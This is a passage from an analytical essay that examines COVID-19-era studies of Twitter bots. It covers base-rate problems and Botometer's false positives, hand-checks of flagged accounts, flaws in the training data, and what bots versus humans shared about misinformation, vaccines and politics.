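Suppose a score is 6.7 times as common among bots as among humans. The formula gives an account with that score a 54% probability of being a bot, which was Xu and Sasahara's threshold. But if only 5% of the accounts in a discussion are bots, the probability is 26%, and if 1% are bots, it is 6%.

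Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, call this circular in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. Researchers must assume how many bots there are before they can estimate the number, and those who choose a threshold for the ordinary bot score make the same assumption less openly. The 15% figure is the top of the range that Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 with an earlier version of Botometer. Gallwitz and Kreil add that nobody had checked that estimate by hand.

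### Why most flagged accounts can be human

A bot-detection tool can classify most accounts correctly and still flag more humans than bots. In a hypothetical discussion with 100,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, a tool that detects 80% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans would flag 4,000 bots and 9,500 humans.

| | Accounts | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Humans | 95,000 | 9,500 |
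| Total | 100,000 | 13,500 |

Only 30% of the flagged accounts are bots. A study that counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 13.5% of the accounts were bots, almost three times the true figure, and its findings about bot behaviour would mostly describe people. This happens because humans far outnumber bots, so there are many more humans to misclassify.

The usual measure of a detection tool's quality, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't reveal this problem. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.99 for version 4 of Botometer. But the AUC is the same whether bots are half of all accounts or one in a hundred, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged accounts are human.

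*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) measured how much false positives affect automatic bot detection. The first version came out on 31 March 2020, the day of Carley's seminar. In June, Kaiser told a German radio station that colleagues kept announcing that "N% of bots" were taking part in debates about some hashtag. He said he and Rauchfleisch had published early because "we are publicly doubting what is happening right now" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *bot or not*, 2020).

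Researchers ran version 3 of Botometer every day for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts. The humans included members of the American Congress and the German parliament, and the bots included hundreds that openly identified as bots. The sample also included accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. These should have been easy cases, but the AUC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that the makers had reported for an earlier version.

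Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then reweighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots. At an unusually strict threshold of 0.76, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. In a discussion with 100,000 accounts, it would flag 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and about 2,100 humans, so a study would report that 5% of the accounts were bots instead of 15%. The 12,000 missed bots would far outnumber the flagged humans, though critics of Botometer tend to concentrate on the humans. If only 5% of the accounts were bots and Botometer made errors at the same rates, about 70% of the flagged accounts would be human.

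The results were much better in English. The AUC for distinguishing declared bots from politicians was 0.93 when the politicians were American, but only 0.77 when they were German. Most of the pandemic studies used English-language tweets, so the higher figure probably applies better to them. However, both figures come from declared bots, which are a poor model for bots that pose as people.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the declared bots in the main list scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, compared with only 0.6% of the American politicians. Repeating a study a month later could therefore produce a different list of bots, even with the same accounts and threshold.

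### Accounts checked by hand

The strongest evidence against the bot labels comes from people who examined the flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study of German political parties' followers that had classified 9.9% as bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold of 0.76 in 2019, they classified 51.8% as bots. They then took every 2,500th account from the list of supposed bots, 109 in all, and examined each one's tweets, posting times and apps. They found no bots. If 3% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of this size would have had only about a 4% chance of containing none.

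Gallwitz and Kreil also asked Adam Dunn's team for the list of accounts classed as bots in *Limited role of bots*, a study of what American users could have seen about vaccines. Dunn's team was the only one that gave them its data. Botometer had flagged almost 198,000 of 5.1 million accounts, and Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of those flagged, at regular intervals. Eleven no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the other 121 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. These included a paediatrician in California, a former director at the WHO and the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. At least two accounts were in the vaccine data only because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations while seeking a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

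Five accounts were at least partly automated, and none spread claims against vaccines. One posted job openings in Dutch science, and another retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy.

Both of those samples predate the pandemic, but Gallwitz and Kreil describe two studies that checked accounts discussing COVID-19. One examined 500 randomly chosen users who had tweeted about masks. Botometer flagged 29 of them, but the researchers concluded after reading their tweets that all 500 were human. The other was the study of vaccine tweets, which found that one of 68 flagged accounts was automated. Together, the two studies found one automated account among the 97 that Botometer had flagged.

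The study of masks is especially useful because the researchers also checked the accounts that Botometer had not flagged. If bots had been 15% of the accounts, as the complete automation probability assumes, a random sample of 500 should have contained about 75. The researchers found none, which suggests either that bots were rare in that discussion or that the researchers couldn't recognise them.

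The second possibility is hard to rule out. A person reading an account's tweets may not notice that software is posting them, especially if it only retweets. The worst bots may also have disappeared before anyone looked. But even if all 11 missing accounts in Dunn's data had been bots, only 16 of the 132 accounts (12%) would have been automated, which is too few to support the original classification.

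Gallwitz and Kreil say that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Their claim is too strong if it means that nobody else has found one. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes one collection of accounts that spammed for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election, and another of automated accounts that one person reportedly ran to promote right-wing politics in the United States. Malicious bots may still be a tiny share of the accounts that Botometer flags.

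### What the tools learned from

Hays and colleagues explain how a bot-detection tool can be nearly perfect in tests but poor in practice. They examined the main collections of labelled Twitter accounts and found that very simple rules could separate bots from humans in most of them.

In one popular collection, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98% of the accounts correctly as human or automated. The humans came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account asked people who tweeted about earthquakes for more information and researchers counted those who answered as human. BotometerLite and later versions of Botometer were trained on this collection. In another collection, checking whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, only five percentage points below the best available system.

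A more complicated program could also learn an accident of how its training accounts were collected, such as humans tweeting about earthquakes, and then fail on accounts collected differently, without anyone noticing what it had learned. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained a program on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each collection in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of bots and humans correctly identified, on which guessing scores 50%. The program scored between 52% and 62% in seven of the ten tests. It did better on the other three collections, which shared data with the training collections or were collected by similar methods.

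Hays and colleagues did not test Botometer. In their comparison of single collections, they used only four counts from each profile, such as followers and tweets, and a tool with 1,000 features might be more accurate on accounts it was not trained on. But the makers of BotometerLite had already found a similar problem. When they trained a program on one collection and tested it on another, it sometimes did worse than guessing, which suggests that the collections were labelled inconsistently. BotometerLite had an AUC of 0.99 for verified humans and openly declared bots, but 0.60 for a collection of Italian accounts that researchers had labelled by hand.

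Some of the labels are doubtful too. A major source of "bots" in Botometer's training data was a study of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that study called them "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. In a collection that Botometer's makers labelled, the annotators agreed with each other about 75% of the time. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, a 2023 critique of the field, also treats data selection and model training as sources of bias.

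### New users and busy partisans

People who had just joined Twitter were especially likely to be mistaken for bots, and there may have been many of them in the spring of 2020. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave a new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts in their German sample had only ever tweeted once. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help in 2017.

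BotometerLite gives an account a lower bot score if it has many followers or likes, and a higher one if it follows other accounts quickly. Suppose a nurse joins Twitter one evening in March 2020 to keep up with the news. She follows 200 accounts in five hours, retweets two warnings about the virus, and has three followers. She has followed an average of 40 accounts an hour since joining, while someone who has followed 600 accounts in five years has averaged about one every three days. A tool trained to recognise fake followers could easily mistake her for one.

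Botometer can also mistake very active people for bots. The researchers who checked 500 accounts in the mask debate called many of the ones it had flagged "simply hyper-active tweeters". Someone who retweets political posts all day resembles a program that does so, and several of Botometer's features measure this behaviour. Political prejudice can add to the problem, because people who label accounts are more likely to consider an account a bot if they disagree with it. Some accounts in Botometer's training data were labelled bots because they took part in "follow trains", in which human activists follow each other to gain followers.

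The sampling can make this worse. *#IStandWithDan versus #DictatorDan*, a study of Twitter arguments about COVID-19 restrictions in the Australian state of Victoria, scored only the 1,000 most active accounts for each hashtag because of limits on the tools. It made sense to look at these accounts because they posted by far the most tweets, but they are also likely to include the most obsessive people.

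If one side of a debate has more people who tweet constantly, a bot-detection tool can show a difference in the share of bots that doesn't exist. Take two hypothetical groups, one that shares misinformation and one that corrects it. In both, 3% of the accounts are bots, and the tool catches 70% of them. It wrongly flags 18% of the humans in the first group, who tweet constantly, and 9% of those in the second.

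| Per 1,000 accounts | Sharing misinformation | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Bots caught | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Humans wrongly flagged | 175 of 970 | 87 of 970 |
| Apparent share of bots | 20% | 11% |

A researcher would conclude that the first group had almost twice as many bots. That result resembles the Carnegie Mellon finding that 19% of misinformed users and 11% of informed ones were bots. The finding may still be right, but nobody has measured Bot-hunter's error rate separately for those two groups, so the finding doesn't establish that the difference was real.

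The same objection applies to Ferrara's result, since Botometer may have given high bot scores to QAnon supporters who tweeted often. To rule this out, he needed to manually check a sample of the accounts that posted the slogans.

False positives strengthen the claim that humans did most of the spreading, and only missed bots could weaken it. If many of the accounts labeled as bots in the March 2020 data were people, then people posted even more of the low-credibility links than Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer reported.

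### The toolmakers' reply

Botometer's developers accept much of this and mostly blame how researchers use the tool. *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, includes an example in which changing the threshold reverses the result. In their chapter, Yang and colleagues say it is problematic to treat every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot, partly because some accounts mix automated and manual posting. They advise researchers to compare two groups' full score distributions, or at least to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. For the best accuracy, they recommend labelling accounts from the discussion being studied and training a new program on them.

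This is good advice, and few of the pandemic studies followed it. But comparing distributions doesn't solve the problem of unequal errors. In the hypothetical example, the people in the first group score higher than those in the second, so their whole distribution would be higher too. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against the method for a similar reason. Their groups had noticeably different distributions even though all the accounts were human.

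Botometer's developers also argue that critics tested old versions. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that version 4 performed better and dealt with some of their objections, but it came too late for Ferrara's study, which he wrote in April 2020. Gallwitz and Kreil still found misjudged accounts in May 2022, the same month Botometer gave President Biden's official account a bot score of 3.8 out of 5. By then the website had begun to warn users that the score for an inactive account might be inaccurate.

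Better test results on well-known accounts can also be misleading. Botometer classed 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% a year later. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that somebody added the members' accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That would make Botometer more accurate for a senator, but not for a retired teacher who tweets just as often.

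Botometer's makers also argued that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found one such case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts, which explains those errors. The pandemic studies collected only accounts that had recently tweeted, so the errors may be of little use in judging them.

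The defence works better for groups of accounts than for individual ones. A tool can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags and still give bots higher scores on average. In the first hypothetical example, bots are 5% of all accounts but 30% of the flagged ones, so flagging is a reasonable way to choose which accounts to read. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend using Botometer in roughly this way, as one step before a person investigates, but most of the pandemic studies used the scores without that investigation.

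### Missing accounts and lost data

Botometer has to fetch an account's tweets when it scores the account, so it can't score one that Twitter has already suspended. *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* gives suspension as one reason some accounts had no score, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* left out accounts it couldn't score.

Suspensions can hide many bots from researchers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and Twitter suspends half of the bots and 5% of the humans before the researchers run Botometer. They can then score only 50 bots and 855 humans, so even a perfect tool would put the share of bots at 5.5% instead of 10%. BotometerLite is less vulnerable to this problem because it can use the profile that came with the original tweet, which gives the Indiana team's March 2020 study an advantage over Ferrara's.

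Checking the old results has since become much harder. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company ended free access to its API in 2023. Yang and colleagues report that this led researchers to cancel or suspend many projects, including work on bots. Botometer depended on the API to calculate its scores. In their chapter, Yang and colleagues still recommend the tool, but scoring large numbers of accounts requires a developer account with Twitter. Europe's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data, though Yang and colleagues are unsure whether researchers will get what they need.

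Anyone who now wants to recover the tweets in Ferrara's study from their published identification numbers has to get them from X, and can't get those that users or the company have deleted. Researchers who saved complete tweets in 2020 still have the profile data needed to run a tool like BotometerLite.

### Accounts that use language models

Bots have also changed since 2020, when the accounts with high scores mostly retweeted or posted in fixed formats. Language models can now write original posts for bots, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that bot operators had begun using them. Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, warn that this may undermine detection methods that rely on profiles or text, which would include BotometerLite and much of Botometer. They propose looking at who follows whom instead. *Generalizable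 Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) adds that detectors still perform poorly on collections of accounts they weren't trained on, which was already the main problem in 2019.

Language models might also help to find bots, but small ones did poorly in an early test. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (Veit and Lones, 2025) tested three small models on judging accounts from their profiles, without any special training. The best classified about 57% of accounts correctly. The worst managed 30%, largely because it gave no usable answer for 45% of them. Adding each user's latest three tweets made all three models less accurate. Older kinds of language model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 76% to 77%.

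All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the leading systems of the time, and the result doesn't show what a stronger model could do. Veit and Lones also didn't test specifically for accounts that use language models. The labels are a problem here too, because the collection they used, TwiBot-22, got its labels from a combination of hand-written rules and seven existing detection programs. The 77% accuracy is therefore how often the new detector agreed with these older methods. If they had mislabelled a person as a bot, the new detector's correct answer would count as an error.

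## What bots shared and what humans shared

Accounts that looked automated were more likely than others to share misinformation in some discussions but not in others, and the differences were mostly modest. Much of what these accounts posted was case counts, headlines and political argument. The detection tools made mistakes, so the "bots" in these comparisons include an unknown number of people.

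### Tweets that made false claims

Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer found that bots were hardly more common among accounts linking to low-credibility websites than among all accounts that shared links. But identifying misinformation from a list of websites misses false claims that people type out themselves. Two other studies looked at what each tweet claimed.

For *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (2020), Shahan Ali Memon and Kathleen Carley searched Twitter on three days in March and June 2020, combining "coronavirus" or "covid" with words such as "bleach", "5G" and "bioweapon". An annotator then sorted 4,573 of the tweets by hand into 17 categories. Conspiracy theories, fake cures and other false claims counted as −1, while accurate advice, corrections and sarcasm counted as +1. They called users with a negative total "misinformed" and those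 with a positive total "informed". Most users had only one tweet in the sample, so one sarcastic tweet about drinking bleach could get a user labeled "informed".

At a threshold of 0.75, Bot-hunter classified 202 of the 1,043 misinformed users (19%) and 184 of the 1,697 informed users (11%) as bots. Of the 386 bots in the two groups, 52% were misinformed, compared with 36% of the 2,354 humans, but humans still made up four-fifths of the misinformed users. Both rates of misinformed accounts, 52% and 36%, are high because the search terms were chosen to find misinformation.

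In *Angry but Accurate*, Choi and Ferrara (2026) made a much larger comparison and found no clear difference in Botometer scores between accounts that tweeted in support of false claims and accounts that tweeted against them. They started with 15,374 false claims, mostly from fact-checkers, and retrieved the 100 tweets from 2020 and 2021 that best matched each one. A language model classified each tweet as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither, which produced 195,922 supporting tweets and 68,815 opposing ones.

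Choi measured the differences with a statistic called Cliff's delta. If you pick one tweet supporting misinformation and one opposing it at random, delta is the probability that the supporting tweet has the higher value minus the probability that the opposing tweet does. It is 0 when neither group tends to have higher values, and 1 or −1 when the groups don't overlap. The largest difference was in sadness, with a delta of −0.125, which means the opposing tweets were slightly sadder. Choi listed every feature with a delta beyond 0.05 in either direction, and the bot score wasn't among them.

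The two results conflict less than they seem to. For a yes-or-no label such as Bot-hunter's, delta is the difference between two proportions, so Memon and Carley's gap of 8.5 percentage points is a delta of 0.085. Choi's classifier was right 83% of the time in tests. If 17% of the tweets in each group really belonged in the other, a true delta of 0.085 would shrink to about 0.056, only just above the cut-off. Scores and yes-or-no labels aren't strictly comparable, but Choi's result is better evidence against a large difference between bots and humans than against a small one. Choi's data also exclude suspended accounts, which may have included the worst bots.

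### Bots and disinformation campaigns

Memon and Carley's figures don't support their claim that "more than 1/5th" of the misinformation posts in their data could be the result of disinformation campaigns. Even the share of misinformed users who were bots, 19.4%, is less than a fifth.

The figure is also a share of accounts, not tweets, so the bots' share of the false tweets could have been much lower or higher.

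An automated account doesn't have to belong to a campaign. Someone might program one to retweet posts about garlic cures because they believe in them, or because the links earn advertising money. The informed users included 184 bots, so treating bots as proof of a campaign would also mean concluding that someone was running one to spread accurate information.

Memon and Carley also describe the misinformed users as "denser, and more organized". Density is the number of links between accounts divided by the number of possible links. Counting retweets, mentions and replies, it was 0.00097 for the misinformed users and 0.00065 for the informed ones. But the number of possible links rises roughly with the square of the number of accounts, so a smaller group will have a higher density even if its members have just as many links each. The misinformed users had slightly fewer links per account,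 at 0.89 (826 links among 923 accounts) compared with 0.98 (1,489 among 1,515) for the informed users.

Memon and Carley classified misinformed users by their attitude to vaccines, and found that bots made up 19% of opponents (82 of 423) and 17% of supporters (37 of 224). This difference could easily be due to chance. If an anti-vaccine campaign had been running many of the bots, we might expect them to be concentrated among opponents.

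### Political complaints

*Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2022) compares what bots and humans discussed. It uses English-language tweets with four common COVID-19 hashtags from 16 March to 15 June 2020, starting four days after Ferrara's data end. It sets a strict Botometer threshold of 0.8 and separates ordinary bots from "self-declared" ones, such as accounts that automatically post case numbers.

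They assigned accounts to the self-declared group using another Botometer score, which measures how closely an account resembles bots listed on a public website. An account could therefore be labelled "self-declared" even if its owner had never said it was a bot. In their table, 4.2% of 205,298 accounts are ordinary bots and another 4.2% are self-declared bots. Elsewhere they write that the threshold classified about 14% of accounts as bots, which doesn't match the table.

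Ordinary bots posted an average of 123 tweets each, self-declared bots 121 and other accounts 42. The researchers identified 18 subjects with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same tweets, and named each subject after reading its most characteristic tweets. Self-declared bots were most overrepresented in case reports from Africa and the Indian state of Maharashtra, a subject that included 18% of them and 10% or 11% of the other groups. Ordinary bots were most overrepresented in tweets about Trump's handling of the pandemic, which typically called him irresponsible or a liar. They were also slightly overrepresented in complaints about dishonesty and poor leadership.

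This is almost the opposite of the pro-Trump QAnon material that Ferrara found. Both findings could be right, since the dates and search terms differed and perhaps only a few high-scoring accounts posted the QAnon phrases. The contrast suggests that bots had no single political purpose.

Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez did not find "large amounts of misinformation on health issues", but they used a topic model, which is a poor way to look for it. A tweet claiming that a vaccine contains microchips and a tweet ridiculing the idea use many of the same words, so the model could easily put them under the same topic.

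The researchers also emphasise that bots were more negative than humans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average tone was −0.016 for ordinary bots and 0.011 for humans. This gap is tiny compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.4. It is statistically significant because there were ten million tweets, but it is too small for a reader to notice and doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that somebody was using bots to "criticize and harass political opponents".

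### Hashtags that appear together

Members of the same team looked more closely at subjects that attracted misinformation. In *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots*, Suarez-Lledo, Ortega-Martin and colleagues (2025) examined 107,173 posts from the same period about vaccines, hydroxychloroquine, Bill Gates, 5G and several other topics. They excluded self-declared bots and attributed 14.8% of the posts to other likely bots.

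They drew a network in which each hashtag is a point, and two hashtags are linked if they appear in the same post. The link is stronger when more posts contain both. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into communities, which are sets of hashtags that tend to appear together.

The algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity, which is the proportion of pairings that fall inside communities minus the proportion expected by chance. For example, in 45 of 100 hashtag pairings, both hashtags might come from the set #billgates, #qanon and #maga. In another 45, both might come from #vaccineswork, #health and #science, and the other ten might combine a hashtag from each set. If each set is treated as a community, 90% of the pairings fall inside one. Random pairing would put 50% there, because each set accounts for half of all hashtag uses, so the modularity is 0.9 −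 0.5 = 0.4.

A community's hashtags needn't express the same opinion. One of the hydroxychloroquine communities contained both #maga, from Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", and #worstpresidentinhistory. These are some of the communities that the researchers found:

| Topic | Communities with more bots | Communities with more nonbots |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | News and countries, with #bioweapon and #ccpvirus; politicians and lockdowns | Gates and other public figures, with #billgatesisevil; medical research; vaccination campaigns |
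| Hydroxychloroquine | Trump, both for and against | Medicines; countries, news and television series |
| Bill Gates | Trump and QAnon, with #depopulationagenda | COVID-19 in general, with #hoaxvirus |
| 5G | Technology; conspiracy theories and misinformation; China | Trump's slogans; #fakenews and #democrathoax |
| "Conspiracy" | Countries, especially Iran; criticism of right-wing parties | #plandemic and #covidiot; #maga and #qanon |

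Bots dominated the QAnon community in posts about Gates, but the community with #qanon in posts that mentioned conspiracies had none. Bots were prominent in communities that blamed China, while humans were slightly more prominent in the one that called Gates evil. The article's text doesn't make clear whether "more bots" means a larger number or a larger share of all bots, which matters because nonbots wrote almost six times as many posts as bots did.

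Suarez-Lledo and colleagues conclude that hashtags about Trump and QAnon were common among bots. Their main evidence is a table of each group's ten most common pairs of hashtags, but its labels seem to be swapped. The table lists #maga and #kag ("Keep America Great", Trump's 2020 slogan) under nonbots, while the text attributes the pair to bots. The pairings listed under "bots" also outnumber those under "nonbots" by 3,459 to 665, which would be strange if bots wrote only 14.8% of the posts.

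The percentages are misleading too. The table gives #kag and #maga as 8%, but its percentages are based on totals of 3,459 and 665, which count only the ten pairs listed for each group. The pair appeared 53 times in 15,862 posts by likely bots, or 0.33%. Some of the results are below, with the labels corrected and the counts divided by each group's posts. For a pair outside a group's top ten, the tenth pair's share is the upper limit.

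| Pair of hashtags | Share of bots' posts | Share of nonbots' posts |
|---|---|---|
| #hydroxychloroquine and #trump | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| #climatechange and #sustainability | 0.67% | At most 0.29% |
| #lka and #srilanka | 0.54% | At most 0.29% |
| #kag and #maga | 0.33% | At most 0.29% |
| #kag and #qanon | 0.21% | At most 0.29% |
| #coronavirushoax and #prisonearth | At most 0.19% | 0.31% |

Bots paired #kag with #maga more often than nonbots did, though perhaps only slightly. Nonbots might have paired #kag with #qanon just as often as bots did. Bots were twice as likely to pair #climatechange with #sustainability as to pair #kag with #maga, so promoting Trump's movement was not their main activity.

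The pair #coronavirushoax and #prisonearth was more common among nonbots. It appeared 280 times, as did three other pairs combining #prisonearth, #policestate and #digitalvirus. Most likely, 280 posts contained the same string of hashtags, perhaps because people were copying or retweeting one message. The researchers say that nonbots often used such hashtags ironically, and bots may have been passing on jokes too.

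### News feeds and research papers

Many bots relayed news. Al-Rawi and Shukla (2020), in *Bots as Active News Promoters*, collected 50.8 million tweets with the hashtags #COVID19 and #COVID-19 from 12 February to 18 April 2020. They ran Botometer on the 1,000 most active accounts and, using a threshold of 3 out of 5, found 127 likely bots. The busiest, @coronavid19_bot, posted 16,484 times, or about 246 times a day.

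The bots' four main subjects were total cases, COVID-19 news, survival skills and staying at home. Of the 30 accounts they mentioned most, a third belonged to mainstream media and 30% to health agencies and other official bodies. The bots used #survival, #bushcraft and #prepper 21,215 times. Wilderness survival advice isn't necessarily misinformation. Al-Rawi and Shukla suspect that many of the bots were meant to earn money by sending readers to websites.

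At least one account was less innocent. It posted 685 messages, including praise for China's response to the pandemic and unverified claims that traditional Chinese medicine could cure COVID-19. Botometer couldn't score it because its tweets had disappeared, so it may not have been a bot. Twelve accounts with "bot" in their names, including @Bot_Corona_V, scored just below 3, which suggests that Botometer missed some of the most obvious bots.

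Al-Rawi and Shukla point out that they searched for hashtags that official bodies and academics used. A search for #Wuhanvirus might have found very different bots. They also looked only at extremely active accounts, which favours feeds that post every new case count. Their results show that many bots relayed ordinary news, but not that most did.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, studied 54,919 tweets from 16 to 22 January 2022. They classed 22% of the accounts as bots, using a Botometer threshold of 0.5. The bots tweeted mostly about case numbers, deaths, data and vaccine research, while humans wrote about their own health, treatment, money and daily life.

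"Convoy" was one of the words humans used most. The researchers interpret it as interest in travel between cities, but it probably refers to the Canadian truckers who set out that week to protest vaccine requirements. If so, the humans in this sample were discussing one of the most divisive issues of the pandemic while the bots were reporting case counts.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the bots were posing as news organisations to manipulate politics. Their evidence is that many had a logo as a profile picture and words such as "news" and "world" in their descriptions, but real news organisations have those too. One of the accounts they classed as bots had more than ten million followers, which would be very unusual for an impostor. The researchers admit that it is very difficult to tell the bots from genuine official accounts, which undermines their claim that the bots were in disguise.

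Bots also shared scientific papers. Ye and Na (2020), in *Profiling Bot Accounts Mentioning COVID-19 Publications on Twitter*, found that explicit bots made up 0.45% of their sample but posted 2.9% of the tweets about papers on COVID-19. The average explicit bot therefore posted more than six times as many of these tweets as the average account.

People can share papers just as mechanically. *The unbearable emptiness of tweeting*, published in 2017, examined tweets about dental research from 2,202 American accounts and attributed only 2.5% to bots. Most came from accounts that seemed to belong to people but posted only retweets or a paper's title and link, which anyone could post by clicking the Twitter icon on the paper's webpage. This makes it harder to tell bots from humans by what they share. Xu and Sasahara found that the two groups' favourite words and websites overlapped, which is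 less surprising if many people were also passing on headlines.

### Vaccines in English and Spanish

After vaccines became available, some likely bots were more positive about them than humans were. *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* covers tweets from 11 December 2020 to 31 August 2021 with hashtags for the Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. The researchers classed 8.9% of 102,844 accounts as bots, and those accounts posted 11% of the tweets.

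In the first two months, humans worried about side effects and supplies while bots posted that the vaccines worked. In March and April 2021, discussion turned to rare blood clots. Humans shared reports of investigations and deaths, while bots emphasised how rare the clots were and that Johnson & Johnson vaccinations could resume. In June and July, humans doubted that vaccines would work against the new Delta variant, but bots posted that the vaccines worked against it.

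The researchers drew this contrast from reading tweets that contained common words, and they illustrate it with 23 examples. They don't report how many tweets in each group were positive, so it is hard to know how typical the examples are. Many of the bots' tweets were headlines from news organisations such as the *Straits Times* and AFP, which suggests automated feeds rather than a campaign for vaccination. One supposed bot, which sounds like a person, replied to two other users to celebrate vaccines as a success for Brexit.

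The choice of hashtags also affected the result, because news organisations and investors often refer to vaccines by manufacturer, while people who believe that all vaccines are part of a plot have less reason to. This can explain why bots seemed favourable to vaccines here, while Pierri and colleagues, who searched much more widely in 2021, found slightly higher bot scores for tweets with low-credibility links.

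The Spanish-language debate looked different. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* (Ruiz-Núñez, Segado-Fernández et al., 2022) compared users of #yomevacuno ("I'm getting vaccinated") with users of #yonomevacuno ("I'm not getting vaccinated") between 24 December 2020 and 30 April 2021. Using a Botometer threshold of 0.76, it identified 162 bots among the 2,583 accounts in the first group (6.3%) and 420 among the 4,663 in the second (9.0%).

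The abstract gives much higher figures, 14.3% and 16.2%, but the lower figures match the detailed results. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, though counting as bots all the accounts that Botometer couldn't score would give figures close to those in the abstract.

Bots were more common on the anti-vaccine side, but on both sides they posted about as much as humans did. On the anti-vaccine side, bots posted 17.3 messages each on average, compared with 16.6 for humans. On the other side, bots posted 1.9 and humans 2.0. This could mean that the bots imitated people well, or that many of the accounts classified as bots were run by people.

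Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues also categorised what the bots posted. Of the bots on the anti-vaccine side, 44% posted anti-vaccine material, conspiracy theories or denials that the pandemic was real. Another 33% posted hashtags, images or other messages with no clear opinion, 19% posted about politics, and 4% went against the rest of the group. The researchers didn't categorise the humans' messages in the same way, so we can't tell whether the bots were more extreme than the people around them.

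### Comparing the studies

The studies disagree partly because they used different search terms. Researchers who searched for official hashtags or the names of vaccine manufacturers mostly found bots relaying news. Memon and Carley, who searched for words like "bleach" and "bioweapon", found bots posting misinformation. Their search would pick up little from an account that tweets every new case count, and a search for official hashtags might miss an account that promotes bleach.

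| Study | Dates of tweets | Tool and threshold | Share of accounts counted as bots | What bots shared more of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | 21 January to 12 March 2020 | Botometer, highest-scoring tenth against lowest | Not estimated | QAnon and Infowars phrases, news updates |
| Al-Rawi and Shukla | 12 February to 18 April 2020 | Botometer, 3 out of 5 | 12.7% of the 1,000 most active | Mostly case counts and news, but no human comparison |
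| Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer | 9 to 29 March 2020 | BotometerLite, 0.5 | 11.7% of accounts sharing links | Low-credibility links, mainly because a few bots were very active |
| Memon and Carley | Three weeks in March and June 2020 | Bot-hunter, 0.75 | 14% | False claims |
| Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez | 16 March to 15 June 2020 | Botometer, 0.8 | 4.2%, plus 4.2% self-declared | Criticism of Trump; case reports from self-declared bots |
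| Suarez-Lledo and colleagues | 16 March to 15 June 2020 | Botometer, 0.8 | 14.8% of posts | Hashtags about politics and China, some of them conspiratorial |
| Choi | 2020 and 2021 | Botometer, no threshold | Not estimated | No clear difference in false claims |
| *Social Bots’ Involvement* | 11 December 2020 to 31 August 2021 | Botometer, 0.5 | 8.9% | Favourable news about vaccines |
| Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues | 24 December 2020 to 30 April 2021 | Botometer, 0.76 | 6.3% for vaccination, 9.0% against | The anti-vaccine hashtag |
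| Zhang and colleagues | 16 to 22 January 2022 | Botometer, 0.5 | 22% | Case counts and health news |

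## Whom bots reached and whether they moved first

As Nyhan and Dunn argued, a bot that posts constantly may still have little effect if few people see its tweets. Its audience depends on how many people follow it and how many of them retweet it. A bot that shares a claim before it becomes popular also has a better chance of helping it spread than one that joins in later. Researchers usually have to estimate influence from followers, retweets and posting times.

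### Followers

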